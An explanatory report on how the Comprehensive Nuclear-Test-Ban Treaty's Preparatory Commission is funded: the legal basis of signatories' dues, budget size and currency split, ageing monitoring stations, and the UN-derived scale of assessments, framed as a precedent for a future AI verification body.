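# How the nuclear test-ban treaty's Preparatory Commission is financed, and what that implies for an AI verification body

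## What is the Preparatory Commission, and why do signatories owe it money?

The Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization is an international organisation in Vienna. It builds and runs a worldwide network of stations that detect nuclear explosions, so that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 will have a working verification system if it ever takes legal effect. Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force, but each of the 188 states that have signed it owes a share of the Commission's budget, which was $139.31 million for 2025. An international body meant to check limits on AI could face a similar wait between signature and legal force, and the Commission is an example of how governments have funded a verification body during that wait.

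The Commission and the press often use CTBTO for the body that exists today, but strictly the initials belong to the permanent organisation that will replace it once the treaty is in force.

### The treaty and the states that hold it up

Article I obliges each State Party "not to carry out any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (full English text in Slovenia's ratification law, *Zakon o ratifikaciji Pogodbe o celoviti prepovedi jedrskih poskusov* (1999), in the gazette Uradni list RS). The ban has no lower limit on the size of the explosion. It covers civil and military explosions in all environments, according to the Commission's staff in the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025).

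Diplomats negotiated the treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva that decides by consensus. India refused to agree to the text, so Australia's ambassador, Richard Butler, took it to the United Nations General Assembly. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya against, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty ctbt* (2026). The treaty opened for signature two weeks later.

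That manoeuvre got around India's veto on adoption, but the treaty's terms gave India a second veto, over entry into force. A state first signs a treaty like this and later ratifies it, formally consenting to be bound. The test-ban treaty enters into force 180 days after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it. The negotiators wanted to include every state with some nuclear capability, so they listed those that formally took part in the Conference's 1996 session and also appeared in the International Atomic Energy Agency's lists of countries with nuclear power or research reactors. Any one of the 44, including India, can therefore keep the treaty from entering into force by not ratifying it.

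Thirty-five of the 44 have ratified. The missing nine, as The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* lists them, differ in a way that matters a good deal for the Commission's finances:

| Position | Annex 2 states | Member of the Commission, and so liable for a share of its costs? |
|---|---|---|
| Signed, never ratified | China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, United States | Yes |
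| Signed and ratified, then revoked the ratification in 2023 | Russia | Yes |
| Never signed | India, North Korea, Pakistan | No |

Six of the nine states that keep the treaty out of force are also members of the Preparatory Commission. The United States is one of them, and it pays even though it has not ratified the treaty.

The treaty had 187 signatories at the end of 2025. Tonga signed on 7 July 2026, according to the depositary notice in the United Nations' *Tonga* (2026), and ratified the same day. The CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026) gives the new totals as 188 signatories and 179 ratifications. Nine signatories therefore have not ratified, or no longer count as having ratified: the six in the table and three that are not on the Annex 2 list.

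### Why the signatories set up an interim body

The treaty calls for a verification system that works from the day the treaty enters into force. The system includes 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories, many in remote places, as well as a data centre to analyse the readings and trained inspectors. Nobody could build all this in the 180 days between the last ratification and entry into force. According to the CTBTO's page *The Preparatory Commission*, this is why the signatories decided they needed an interim organisation.

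The signatories created the Commission as a temporary body at a meeting in New York on 19 November 1996, eight weeks after the treaty opened for signature. Bauer and O'Reilly, two Commission officials, note in a 2016 legal account that the signatories expected to wait only a few years for entry into force. The Commission now has 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337, and in mid-2025 it had 340 staff from 92 countries.

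The Commission's decisions are made by the plenary, in which every signatory has one representative. The Provisional Technical Secretariat (the Secretariat) does the daily work under an Executive Secretary, currently Robert Floyd of Australia. Working Group A handles the budget and administration, including staff rules and legal questions, and Working Group B handles verification. Both are open to the member states and make recommendations to the plenary. An Advisory Group of people with international experience in financial matters advises the plenary and the working groups on money.

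The Commission is separate from the United Nations, with its own membership and budget. It follows UN practice on pay and administration and has had a formal relationship agreement with the UN since June 2000, but it cannot draw on the UN's regular budget if its members fail to pay.

The Commission receives assessed and voluntary contributions. Assessed contributions are yearly dues that it bills to each signatory, using the percentages by which states share the UN's regular budget, adjusted for the difference in membership. Signatories are obliged to pay only these dues. Voluntary contributions are anything that states, international organisations or other donors give on top, in cash or in kind (equipment, for example).

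### From signature to bill

The duty to pay comes from a short text that the signatories approved at the New York meeting, the *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996, CTBT/MSS/RES/1). Three of its provisions establish most of that duty.

Under paragraph 4, the Commission "shall be composed of all States which sign the Treaty". A government therefore becomes a member when it signs, without any separate step to join and whether or not it ever ratifies.

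Under paragraph 5(a), the costs of the Commission and its activities, including those of the Secretariat, "shall be met annually by all States Signatories", in line with the UN scale, adjusted for differences in membership and for when each state signed. The Commission "may also benefit from" voluntary contributions. Under 5(b), a state that has not paid in full within 365 days of receiving the request loses its vote until it pays in full.

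Under paragraph 5(c), the Commission may spend the money on capital investment in the monitoring network and the data centre, and on running both provisionally. The duty to pay lasts from the treaty's opening for signature until the end of the first conference of its parties. Governments thought this would take a few years, but the conference has no set date because it depends on the treaty entering into force. The signatories also set no limit on the total and included no clause on leaving the Commission.

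The plenary adopts the budget. Members are supposed to decide by consensus, but if they still disagree after a 24-hour pause, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting can decide matters of substance. In principle, a state can therefore owe its share of a budget it voted against.

According to the CTBTO's *Report of the First Session of the Preparatory Commission* (1997), the plenary adopted financial regulations on its opening day, 20 November 1996, and a first budget and scale of assessments on 7 March 1997. Part of that budget covered weeks that had already passed. A separate scale divided up what the UN Secretary-General had spent in 1996 on setting up the new body. By then 142 states had signed. Only 116 of them took part in the session, but the cost clause applies to all signatories, so the 26 absent states were liable too. Another 46 states have since accepted the same terms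 by signing.

Non-signatories owe nothing, even if they host monitoring stations or are due to, because the cost clause covers only signatories. NTI's *CTBTO Preparatory Commission* describes an observer status for these host states, which lets them attend working-group meetings about the network but not take part in decisions.

### What the treaty itself provides

The treaty's own financing clauses, in Article II, apply to the later organisation. Under paragraph 9, its costs "shall be met annually by the States Parties", again on an adjusted UN scale. The wording is nearly identical to that of the resolution, but the important difference is that "States Parties" replaces "States Signatories". Once the treaty is in force, a state that has signed but not ratified will be outside the new organisation and owe it nothing. By then all the Annex 2 states will have ratified, so on present numbers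 this would release only the three other signatories that have not ratified.

If the treaty enters into force, the first conference of its parties must open within 30 days. The Commission's rights, assets and financial obligations would pass to the new organisation at that conference, and the Commission would cease to exist when the conference closes.

Under paragraph 10, the contributions that states have made to the Commission by that point "shall be deducted in an appropriate way from their contributions to the regular budget". The negotiators thus treated the early payments as something like an advance. This was a sensible incentive when everyone expected a short wait, because a government that paid promptly would lose nothing compared with one that held back.

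The Secretariat puts the Commission's total budgetary resources from 1997 to 2025 at about $3.15 billion, more than 22 times the 2025 budget. If the new organisation credited its members under the clause in full and at once, it would have almost no assessed income for two decades, assuming budgets of today's size. Presumably it would not do this. The phrase "in an appropriate way" leaves room to spread out or limit the deduction, but the parties would have to agree on how, and finance ministries can't count on getting their money back soon.

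### What kind of obligation this is

A state can owe the Commission money before it is legally bound by the test ban that the Commission's system exists to verify. China, for instance, is liable for a share of the Commission's costs every year, but Article I does not legally bind it to refrain from testing, because that article applies to States Parties and the treaty is not in force.

Signing the treaty has some legal effect by itself. As Carlson (2019) explains, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main international agreement on how treaties work, already obliges signatories to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A nuclear test would be the obvious example. But this is only a duty to refrain from such acts, and it would be a stretch to derive from it a duty to pay annual contributions.

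Another possible basis is provisional application, in which states agree to apply a treaty, or part of one, before it enters into force. United Nations guidance describes it as useful when a matter is urgent or when states want to build trust in the meantime, which fits the test ban well. But the treaty has no clause providing for it, as Bauer and O'Reilly point out, so the negotiating states would have had to agree to it in some other way.

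The signatories set up a second organisation, which international law regards as separate from the one in the treaty, and gave it "standing as an international organization" under paragraph 7 of the resolution. They owe the money to this second organisation, which has existed since 1996 and does not depend on the treaty being in force. The debt is best understood as membership dues, comparable to those that states owe to other international bodies.

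The requirement to pay is worded as a legal duty. The clause uses "shall" rather than "should", the arrears provision refers to a member's "financial obligations", and there is a penalty for failing to meet them. But the resolution is not a treaty that parliaments approved. It has no ratification procedure of its own and provides no court or arbitrator to rule on an unpaid bill. Its status was unclear enough for someone to seek a formal legal opinion, which Bauer and O'Reilly cite from the *United Nations Juridical Yearbook* for 2012.

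How lawyers classify the resolution probably matters less for the Commission's finances than the penalty for non-payment, which is the loss of a vote in the Commission. A government that accepts the debt still has to get the money through its own budget process every year, and the Commission cannot compel a legislature to provide it.

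## How large is the budget, and what does it buy?

The Commission approved a budget of $81,495,700 plus €57,813,100 for 2025 and $80,615,700 plus €58,693,100 for 2026. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) adds the two currencies at one euro to one dollar, which gives $139,308,800 for each year. Most of this money goes to verification. The budget does not fully cover the growing cost of replacing old equipment.

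### A budget in two currencies

The Commission works in Vienna, so many of its costs are in euros, while others are in dollars. If it collected only dollars, a fall in the dollar would leave it short of money for its euro costs. It therefore sets its budget and collects dues in both currencies, which it calls a split currency system. This moves much of the exchange-rate risk to the members. A government that budgets in dollars needs more of them when the euro rises, even if the Commission asks for the same sums as the year before.

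The one-to-one rate is only a convention for adding the two parts. In a paper of August 2025 the CTBTO converted its accounts at $1 to €0.856, or about $1.17 to the euro. That rate gives noticeably higher totals:

| Budget (millions) | Dollar part | Euro part | Total at €1 = $1 | Total at €1 = $1.17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $81.50 | €57.81 | $139.31 | $149.0 |
| 2026 | $80.62 | €58.69 | $139.31 | $149.2 |

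The headline figure for 2026 is therefore almost $10 million, or 7%, below what the budget would cost in dollars at that rate. Each further rise of ten cents in the euro would add about $5.9 million to the dollar cost. The 2026 budget is level with 2025 only at the one-to-one rate, because the Commission moved $880,000 from the dollar part to the euro part. At $1.17 to the euro, the 2026 budget would cost about $150,000 more than the 2025 budget.

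### How the budget has grown

The Commission's first budget was provisional and covered only four months (UN, *Adoption of the provisional budget for the 1st 4 months*, 1996). By 2007 its annual budget was about $100 million, according to The Washington Times (2007). *CTBTO Clears Path for Leadership Decision* (Kimball, 2020) gives $128 million for 2020. The 2025 headline figure is 39% higher than the 2007 figure and 9% higher than the 2020 figure.

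Inflation more than accounts for the increase. US consumer prices rose by roughly 55% between 2007 and 2025, and by about 24% between 2020 and 2025. In 2025 prices, the 2007 budget was about $155 million and the 2020 budget about $159 million. The 2025 budget of $139.3 million is 10% below the 2007 level and 12% below the 2020 level. Converting the euro part at $1.17 per euro reduces these gaps to about 4% and 6%.

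These comparisons are rough. Neither The Washington Times nor Kimball gives the exchange rate used for the dollar figure, and the euro was worth about $1.37 on average in 2007 and $1.14 in 2020. US prices are also an imperfect guide to the cost of salaries in Vienna or a cable ship in the Indian Ocean. The budget has probably not grown in real terms since 2007, while the network has grown from about 240 stations to 301.

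### What the money pays for

The CTBTO says around 80% of its resources since 1997 have gone to verification, which works out at about $2.5 billion. Verification covers the International Monitoring System (IMS), the International Data Centre in Vienna, and preparations for on-site inspections, which can only take place once the treaty is in force. The remaining 20% covers things like administration, legal work and diplomacy.

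The staff figures look different. At the end of 2025 the Secretariat had 325 people on fixed-term appointments, and about two-thirds of them worked on verification:

| Field of work | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|
| International Data Centre | 103 | 32% |
| International Monitoring System | 78 | 24% |
| On-site inspection | 33 | 10% |
| Quality management and performance monitoring | 4 | 1% |
| Administration | 45 | 14% |
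| Legal and external relations | 37 | 11% |
| Human resources, Executive Secretary's office and internal audit | 25 | 8% |

Verification accounts for a larger share of the money than of the staff, probably because so much of the work is contracted out. Local operators run the stations, which are in 89 countries. At the end of 2025 the Commission had contracts or similar arrangements with 151 stations, covering either testing or operation after certification (the check that a station meets the technical specifications). It committed $96.0 million to purchases and contracts that year, according to the CTBTO.

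The data centre sends the signatories the raw readings and its analyses, an average of 36 gigabytes a day in 2025. The largest on-site inspection item in preparation that year was a field exercise in Namibia in 2026, the first of its kind since 2014.

The network itself is almost complete:

| Type of facility | What it detects or does | Planned | Certified at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic station | Shock waves in the ground, with data sent continuously | 50 | 45 |
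| Auxiliary seismic station | The same, with data sent on request | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic station | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound station | Very low-pitched sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide station | Radioactive particles and, at 40 sites, radioactive gases | 80 | 73 |
| Radionuclide laboratory | Analyses samples from the stations | 16 | 14 |
| Total | | 337 | 307 |

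Another eight stations were in place but not yet certified, two were under construction and five were in contract talks. Work on the remaining 13 had not started. The Commission certified only one station in 2025, an infrasound station in China. The biggest gap was in the equipment that detects radioactive noble gases, which can seep out of an underground explosion. Only 26 of the 40 planned systems were certified.

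*Sustainment of the International Monitoring System* (Pérez Campos, 2025) compares the network's performance on each of North Korea's six nuclear tests, which gives some idea of what the investment has achieved. In 2006, with 180 facilities in place, 22 stations detected the explosion, and analysts could narrow its location to an area of 880 square kilometres. In 2013, with 286 facilities, 96 stations detected a test, and analysts narrowed the area to 181 square kilometres. The size of the area matters because the treaty limits an on-site inspection to 1,000 square kilometres. The extra stations don't account for all of the improvement, because the 2013 explosion was also much stronger, at magnitude 4.9 against 4.1, and so was easier to detect and locate.

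### What the network cost to build

The best single figure for the cost of construction is $557.57 million, the CTBTO's total for the Capital Investment Fund from 1997 to 2025. The fund pays for installing and upgrading stations, and the total averages less than $2 million for each of the 301 stations installed.

The figure includes upgrades, so it overstates the cost of the original construction. Governments also paid for some of the work directly, so the network's total cost was higher than the figure. For example, the United States pledged up to $25.5 million to rebuild a single station in the French Southern Territories, according to the CTBTO's *Large voluntary contribution by the United States*.

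Costs also vary widely around the average. Six of the 11 hydroacoustic stations use hydrophones (underwater microphones) at the end of long seabed cables. *Lifecycle of IMS hydroacoustic hydrophone stations, and technical approach to their sustainment*, by Zampolli, Çorakçı and Metz, describes these as the most expensive stations in the network. HA11, at Wake Island in the Pacific, cost $18 million, and the CTBTO called it the most expensive station it had built. In 2010 a tsunami destroyed another, HA03 in Chile. Rebuilding it took four years and cost more than $20 million, according to the CTBTO's *Welcome back HA03*.

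The Commission has spent $2.5 billion on verification, and less than a quarter of that, $557.57 million, was capital spending to install and upgrade stations. For each dollar of capital spending, it spent about $3.50 on the rest of the system, including station operation, data analysis and inspection planning. A government that judged the cost of such a network by construction alone would badly underestimate it.

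### The funds, and why spending exceeded the budget

The General Fund covers the year's ordinary costs, such as salaries. The Capital Investment Fund and the multiyear funds are separate from it, and the multiyear funds pay for projects that run beyond one budget year. In 2025 the Commission spent $122.5 million from the General Fund, $23.5 million from the Capital Investment Fund and $11.9 million from the multiyear funds. The total of $158.0 million was $18.6 million more than the headline budget.

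This does not mean that the Commission overspent, since it left $5.3 million, or 4.13%, of its General Fund budget unused. About half of the $18.6 million probably comes from the exchange rate. The spending total is in dollars, presumably with euro payments converted at close to market rates, and the same budget comes to $149.0 million at $1.17 to the euro. The rest must be money from earlier years. Stations take years to build or renovate, so capital and multiyear projects can use money that members approved in previous budgets. The total also includes some spending from past cash surpluses.

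The budget is what members have agreed to pay. About 16% of the 2025 dues were still unpaid at the end of that year, so the Commission received less cash than either total suggests.

### Ageing stations

Sustainment means keeping existing stations working, from routine maintenance to replacing whole systems. The Commission calls large-scale replacement or renovation "recapitalization". It certified its first stations in 2000, and much of their equipment has reached the end of its planned life or soon will. The hydrophone stations have a median age of 20 years, and the oldest is 26, according to the CTBTO's *Technical description of the IMS Hydroacoustic Network* (2026).

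So far the Commission has coped partly by keeping sturdier components running past their planned lifespan, while replacing those that fail often or whose failure would shut down a station for a long time. This is sensible up to a point, because lifespans are estimates and some equipment outlasts them. But it also creates a backlog of replacements that the Commission will have to pay for later, which officials and diplomats call "technical debt". The CTBTO now says that running equipment beyond its useful life is not viable.

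In 2023 the Secretariat proposed a two-stage plan. The first stage dealt with the most pressing needs in 2024 and 2025. The second was to be a long-term strategy, for which the staff estimated how long each part of a station should last, using failure records, manufacturers' estimates and reports from station operators. A committee of outside experts advised on the method, as Perez Campos, Grobbelaar and Rocco describe in *Building the International Monitoring System Sustainment Strategy*. The resulting assessment covers the network's needs for the 20 years from 2026.

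*The development of a long term strategy* (Perez Campos and Grobbelaar, 2025) reports that 51% of the stations assessed were in normal operation and 36% were at the recapitalization stage. Spare parts for older equipment were running low, and some specialist suppliers might disappear. Stations built at about the same time could also fail at about the same time. The paper concludes that there is a "critical funding gap", but does not give an amount.

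Perez Campos heads the division that runs the network, so she has a professional interest in a larger budget for it. The performance figures are also less alarming than the warnings. In 2024 the certified stations delivered between 84% and 98% of the data they should have, depending on the type of station, and the EU acknowledged in August 2026 that the levels had stayed high in the first half of the year. But high availability today is weak evidence that it will stay high over the next decade. It partly reflects emergency work, such as the Commission's 18 urgent purchases in 2025 for stations that were out of action or at risk of it. The Commission also had 62 recapitalization projects under way that year and completed 13.

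### Repairing HA8

A single failure can disable part of a monitoring station for years. Hydroacoustic station HA8, off Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean, has two groups of three hydrophones, one north of the island and one south. In March 2014 the northern cable broke 189 kilometres from shore, at a depth of more than 1.5 kilometres, and the northern group sent no data for 12 years.

According to the CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired*, a cable ship loaded in Singapore and sailed to the repair site, where its crew lowered a grapnel (a kind of anchor) to find the cable, cut it and lift one end. They connected that end to test equipment and found that the hydrophones still worked. They then recovered the other end, spliced new armoured cable into the gap and laid it on the seabed. Data reached Vienna again on 17 June 2026, and all 11 hydroacoustic stations were fully operational.

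The CTBTO argues that the operation shows why repair is better than replacement, since it avoided the cost of a complete rebuild. That seems right, but the hydrophones still worked. If they had been dead, the Commission might have faced a bill like the $20 million one in Chile, which is nearly as much as it spent from the Capital Investment Fund in all of 2025. An annual budget of this size has little room for such a bill. The United States and the United Kingdom helped pay for the HA8 work, with smaller support from four other states.

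The regular budget also leaves out most of the upkeep of the 120 auxiliary seismic stations. The treaty assigns those costs to the host countries, and the Commission pays only to authenticate the data and send it to Vienna. Several developing countries have struggled to maintain their stations, and the EU and a few other donors have helped pay for the upkeep.

### Zero nominal growth and the cash surplus

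By late 2025 the Secretariat had a long-term plan for replacing equipment, but the Commission's members did not agree to a larger budget. In November the Commission adopted a budget for 2026 and 2027 with zero nominal growth, so the total stays the same while inflation reduces what it buys. The EU (2025) accepted this but agreed with the Executive Secretary that it would have consequences for sustainment. The *Australian National Statement to the 65th Preparatory Commission Meeting* (2025) says that the Secretariat redirected a significant amount of the reduced budget to sustainment, but that the cuts postponed any decision on how to fund it long-term.

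The G77 (2025), a group of developing countries that negotiates jointly, noted proposed cuts to travel and other areas and insisted that training and technical help for its members must not suffer. In 2026 it asked the Secretariat to keep any adjustment for prices as small as possible, while restating its support for "zero real growth", meaning a budget that rises only with inflation. Such a budget would be larger than the one the Commission adopted, but would still provide no extra money for the backlog.

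A cash surplus helped offset the freeze. When the Commission closes the accounts for a budget period, it owes any money left over to the members. The surplus from 2022 and 2023 was $26.1 million, and the members gave up $12.4 million of it. Of that, $9.9 million went to sustaining the monitoring network, $2.3 million to training and related help for member states, and about $0.1 million to other activities.

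If prices rise by 2.5% a year, a budget frozen at $139.3 million loses about $3.4 million of purchasing power in 2026 and $6.7 million in 2027, or roughly $10 million altogether. The $12.4 million surplus would cover that loss and leave only about $2 million for the backlog. The Commission can spend the surplus only once, and the next one may well be smaller, because it depends on members paying their dues.

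By May 2026 the Commission's financial advisers were concerned about the effect of the freeze on sustainment. The EU (2026) shared this concern, along with one about growing technical debt. The Secretariat had by then proposed an update to the 2027 budget. Working Group A asked for a new version, and the members had still not reached consensus when the plenary met in June (EU, 2026). According to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections*, the Secretariat presented a revised update in July, which the EU supported. The next plenary session is due on 25 November 2026, five weeks before the budget year begins.

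## How is each state's share worked out?

The Commission charges each signatory a percentage of the dollar part of its budget and the same percentage of the euro part. It takes that percentage from the UN scale of assessments, which is based mainly on national income, and raises it slightly to make up for the countries that have not signed the treaty. For 2026, the United States is charged about 22.6% of the budget, China 20.5% and each of the smallest states about 0.001%.

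### How the UN sets its rates

The current scale, for 2025 to 2027, is in the UN General Assembly's resolution 79/249, *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024). The Assembly decides the rates, but the Committee on Contributions, an 18-member expert body, calculates them. According to the Committee's *Report of the Committee on Contributions* (2024), the method has stayed the same since the scale for 2001 to 2003.

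The calculation starts with gross national income, which is everything a country's residents earn at home and abroad. The Committee converts it into dollars, usually at market exchange rates, and works out each country's share of the world total. It does the whole calculation twice, once with average income over three years and once over six, and averages the results. Using several years of income keeps a country's rate from jumping after one good year, but it also makes the scale slow to reflect economic change. The rates for 2025 to 2027 use incomes from 2017 to 2022.

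The first of two forms of relief is for foreign debt. The method assumes that a country repays its debt over eight years, so it subtracts an eighth of the debt from each year's income. High-income countries don't get this deduction.

The second is for countries where income per head is below the world average. The size of the discount depends on how far below the average they are:

discount = 80% × (world average income per head − country's income per head) ÷ world average income per head

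A country with half the world average income per person gets a 40% discount, and one with a tenth of the average gets 72%. Countries above the average make up the difference. As a poorer country's income per person approaches the average, its discount shrinks, so its rate rises faster than its share of world income.

The last step applies three limits:

- No state pays less than 0.001%.
- None of the least developed countries, a UN category for the poorest states, pays more than 0.01%.
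- No state at all pays more than 22%.

The cap for the poorest countries greatly reduces what some of them pay. Bangladesh, with more than 170 million people, pays 0.010%, the same rate as Albania, which has fewer than three million. The 22% ceiling lowers the share of only the United States, whose economy accounts for about a quarter of world income, and other states make up the difference.

### Adjusting for states that have not signed

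The UN rates add up to 100% across 193 member states, but some of those states are not in the Commission. If the Commission simply used the UN rates, it would collect less than its budget. It therefore leaves out the non-signatories and scales up everyone else:

adjusted rate = UN rate ÷ sum of all signatories' UN rates × 100

Nine UN members had not signed the treaty when the Commission adopted its 2026 budget in November 2025. Saudi Arabia has the highest UN rate of the nine, at 1.217%, followed by India at 1.106% and Pakistan at 0.123%. The other six (Mauritius, Syria, North Korea, South Sudan, Bhutan and Tonga) total 0.028%. Together the nine account for 2.474% of the UN scale.

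The Commission also has three members that are not in the UN: the Holy See, the Cook Islands and Niue. The CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) lists all three as having paid their 2026 dues. The UN gives the Holy See a notional rate of 0.001%. If the Commission uses the same rate for the other two, the signatories' rates add up to 100 − 2.474 + 0.003 = 97.529%.

Dividing by 97.529% raises every signatory's rate by about 2.5%. Across the whole 2026 budget, the absence of nine states adds about $3.7 million to the other states' shares, at $1.17 to the euro. Tonga's signature in July 2026 makes almost no difference, but India and Saudi Arabia would together take on about $3.5 million if they signed.

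### Does the 22% ceiling come before or after the adjustment?

The United States would pay 22% of the budget if the Commission applied the 22% ceiling after the adjustment, but 22.56% if the ceiling applies only within the UN scale, because the adjustment then raises the American share. The difference is about $830,000 on the 2026 budget.

The wording suggests that the ceiling is applied before the scale is adjusted for membership. Resolution 79/249 lists the ceiling as an element of the UN's own scale, and the cost clause in the Commission's founding resolution requires the Commission to adjust that scale for membership without mentioning a second ceiling.

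The Commission's 2016 accounts support this reading. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which took its figures from those accounts, reports that the United States contributed $26.456 million of the Commission's $117.288 million in assessed income. The Commission also received $0.714 million in voluntary money. The ministry gives the American share as 22%, but its figures work out to 22.6% of assessed income, or 22.4% with the voluntary money included. The formula predicts about 22.4% for that year. Converting two currencies into dollars could explain a small discrepancy, but the United States paid at least $0.5 million more than a strict 22% ceiling would have allowed.

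The same accounts suggest that the Commission applies new UN rates a year late. Japan contributed $13.14 million for 2016, or about 11% of the total, which is much closer to its UN rate for 2013 to 2015 (10.833%) than to its rate for 2016 to 2018 (9.680%). This is probably because the Assembly tends to adopt a new scale just before Christmas, after the Commission has settled its budget for the following year. The Assembly adopted the current scale on 24 December 2024, which would have been too late for the Commission's 2025 dues. If the Commission followed the same practice, the new rates first affected its members in 2026.

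### What five states owe for 2026

The table applies the formula to the two parts of the 2026 budget, $80.6 million and €58.7 million. Canada stands for a middle-sized payer.

| State | UN rate | Adjusted rate | Dollar part | Euro part | Total at €1 = $1.17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.000% | 22.557% | $18.18 million | €13.24 million | $33.7 million |
| China | 20.004% | 20.511% | $16.53 million | €12.04 million | $30.6 million |
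| Japan | 6.930% | 7.106% | $5.73 million | €4.17 million | $10.6 million |
| Canada | 2.543% | 2.607% | $2.10 million | €1.53 million | $3.9 million |
| A state at the floor, such as Tuvalu | 0.001% | 0.001025% | $827 | €602 | $1,531 |

The Commission approves its own adjusted scale every year, as the CTBTO explains. Its bills could differ slightly from these calculated shares because of rounding or credits from past surpluses.

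Canada's 2024 contribution gives a rough check on its calculated figure for 2026, which is about C$5.3 million at C$1.37 to the US dollar. Global Affairs Canada's *Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* records an assessed contribution of C$4,672,603 for 2024. The two amounts are reasonably close, but comparing them doesn't test the formula, because the budget, the exchange rates and Canada's UN rate differed between the two years.

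Of the UN members that had signed the treaty by the end of 2025, 26 are assessed at the minimum rate, and together they owe about $40,000. Chasing a late payment from one of them could easily cost the Secretariat more than the payment itself.

### How the shares have changed since 1997

China's share has risen greatly since the Commission adopted its first scale, while Japan's has fallen by more than half. The table uses UN rates, so the Commission's own percentages would be slightly higher. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) lists the two most recent scales side by side.

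| State | 1997 | 2013–15 | 2022–24 | 2025–27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.00% | 22.000% | 22.000% | 22.000% |
| Japan | 15.65% | 10.833% | 8.033% | 6.930% |
| Germany | 9.06% | 7.141% | 6.111% | 5.692% |
| China | 0.74% | 5.148% | 15.254% | 20.004% |
| Two largest payers together | 40.65% | 32.833% | 37.254% | 42.004% |

The American rate fell because the Assembly lowered the ceiling from 25% to 22% in 2001. Japan's fell because its economy grew more slowly than the rest of the world's. China's rose because its economy grew quickly and probably also because its low-income discount shrank as its income per head approached the world average.

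The change is even larger in dollars, because the budget has grown too. The Commission's decision of March 1997 provided about $27.8 million for that year (CTBTO Preparatory Commission, 1997, French text). China's share would have been roughly $0.2 million, compared with $30.6 million in 2026.

A rate can also change a lot in one step. The Committee on Contributions has rejected any "scheme of limits", a rule that would restrict how far a state's rate can move from one scale to the next. Without such a limit, China's UN rate rose by 31% between the last two scales. If the Commission applied the new rates a year late, China's dues rose by about $7 million between 2025 and 2026, even though the budget barely changed.

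### Dependence on a few payers

For 2026, the United States and China together owe 43.1% of the budget. The ten largest payers (the United States, China, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy, Canada, South Korea and Russia) owe 74.1%. The other 177 states that were members when the Commission adopted the budget owe the remaining 25.9%.

The top ten payers accounted for slightly more in 1997, about 78% of the UN scale, so dues have become a little less concentrated. The top two account for about as much as they did then. In 1997 they were the United States and Japan, close allies that generally want the same things from the treaty. China has since replaced Japan as the second-largest payer. It is a strategic rival of the United States, and neither country has ratified the treaty. A dispute between them could affect more than two-fifths of the Commission's income.

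This is already a practical problem. By 23 August 2026, China had paid only part of that year's dues, and the United States was not on the CTBTO's lists of states that had paid in full or in part.

The formula does not cover such a gap. It spreads the cost of states that never joined over those that did, but when a member pays late, its share stays the same and no other member's bill goes up. If the United States ceased to be a signatory and the budget stayed the same, every other member's dues would rise by 29% and China's would reach about $39.5 million. As long as the United States remains a signatory and does not pay, the Commission has less income and the United States still owes its dues.

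### The case for using the UN scale

The strongest practical argument for using the UN scale is that it already existed. The signatories didn't need to gather income statistics, negotiate discounts for poor countries or agree on a ceiling. The UN's Committee on Contributions already does the technical work, and its 2024 session lasted almost four weeks.

The Commission's founding resolution had already settled how to divide the costs, so members did not have to negotiate a formula at their first meeting, where it would have been hard to agree on one. Johnson reports in *First Preparatory Commission Meeting of the CTBTO* that the states suspended the meeting on 22 November 1996, after only three days, because they could not agree on the budget, the structure or the staff. A dispute over senior posts had become tied to the other questions.

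Because the Commission uses the UN scale, most of the bargaining over shares happens in New York. In 2024 Russia unexpectedly asked for a recorded vote on the new scale in the General Assembly's budget committee, according to the United Nations. The committee approved it by 151 votes to 5, with one abstention. Russia, Belarus, Comoros, Nicaragua and Sudan voted against it, but all five are members of the Commission and pay on this basis regardless of how they voted. India and Saudi Arabia also have a say in the UN scale, although they pay nothing to the Commission.

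The other main argument is fairness. The Assembly's stated principle is that states should pay broadly according to their "capacity to pay". A flat fee would have cost each of the 187 members about $800,000 in 2026. Germany could easily pay that, but it would have kept many small island states out of the treaty, and one of the treaty's aims is for every country to join. Cost is hardly a reason for a government to stay out when its share is $1,531 a year.

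### The case against it

Governments disagree about whether the scale measures ability to pay. Some members of the Committee on Contributions argued in 2024 that a country's share of world income does not show what it can afford, and that income per head should count for more. The current method takes account of income per head only for countries below the world average. Above that average, it treats a middle-income country and a very rich one the same if their total incomes are equal. Giving income per head more weight would probably help China most, since it has a huge economy but far lower incomes than the United States or Germany. Richer countries would have to pay the difference.

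According to the United Nations, a delegate also complained in that year's budget debate that "there is a constant shifting of financial burdens to developing countries". This is true of the rates, as the table above shows for China, but they mostly follow shifts in world income, as the scale intends them to. The complaint is more convincing about the 22% ceiling, which limits the largest economy's bill and passes the rest to countries with much lower incomes.

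The Committee still uses gross national income, which probably understates what some countries with many workers abroad can afford, because it leaves out transfers such as the money migrants send home. Experts agreed in 1995 that gross national disposable income, which includes these transfers, would in theory be a better measure, but too few governments report it on time for the Committee to use it. By June 2024, only 65 states had supplied figures for 2022, and these states accounted for 39.2% of the scale.

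A different objection is that the scale takes no account of who is being monitored. According to Johnson, Brazil complained at the first session that every state had to pay for a system meant to check on a few nuclear-weapon states. The clearest case today is North Korea, the only country known to have carried out nuclear explosions this century, which pays nothing because it has not signed the treaty.

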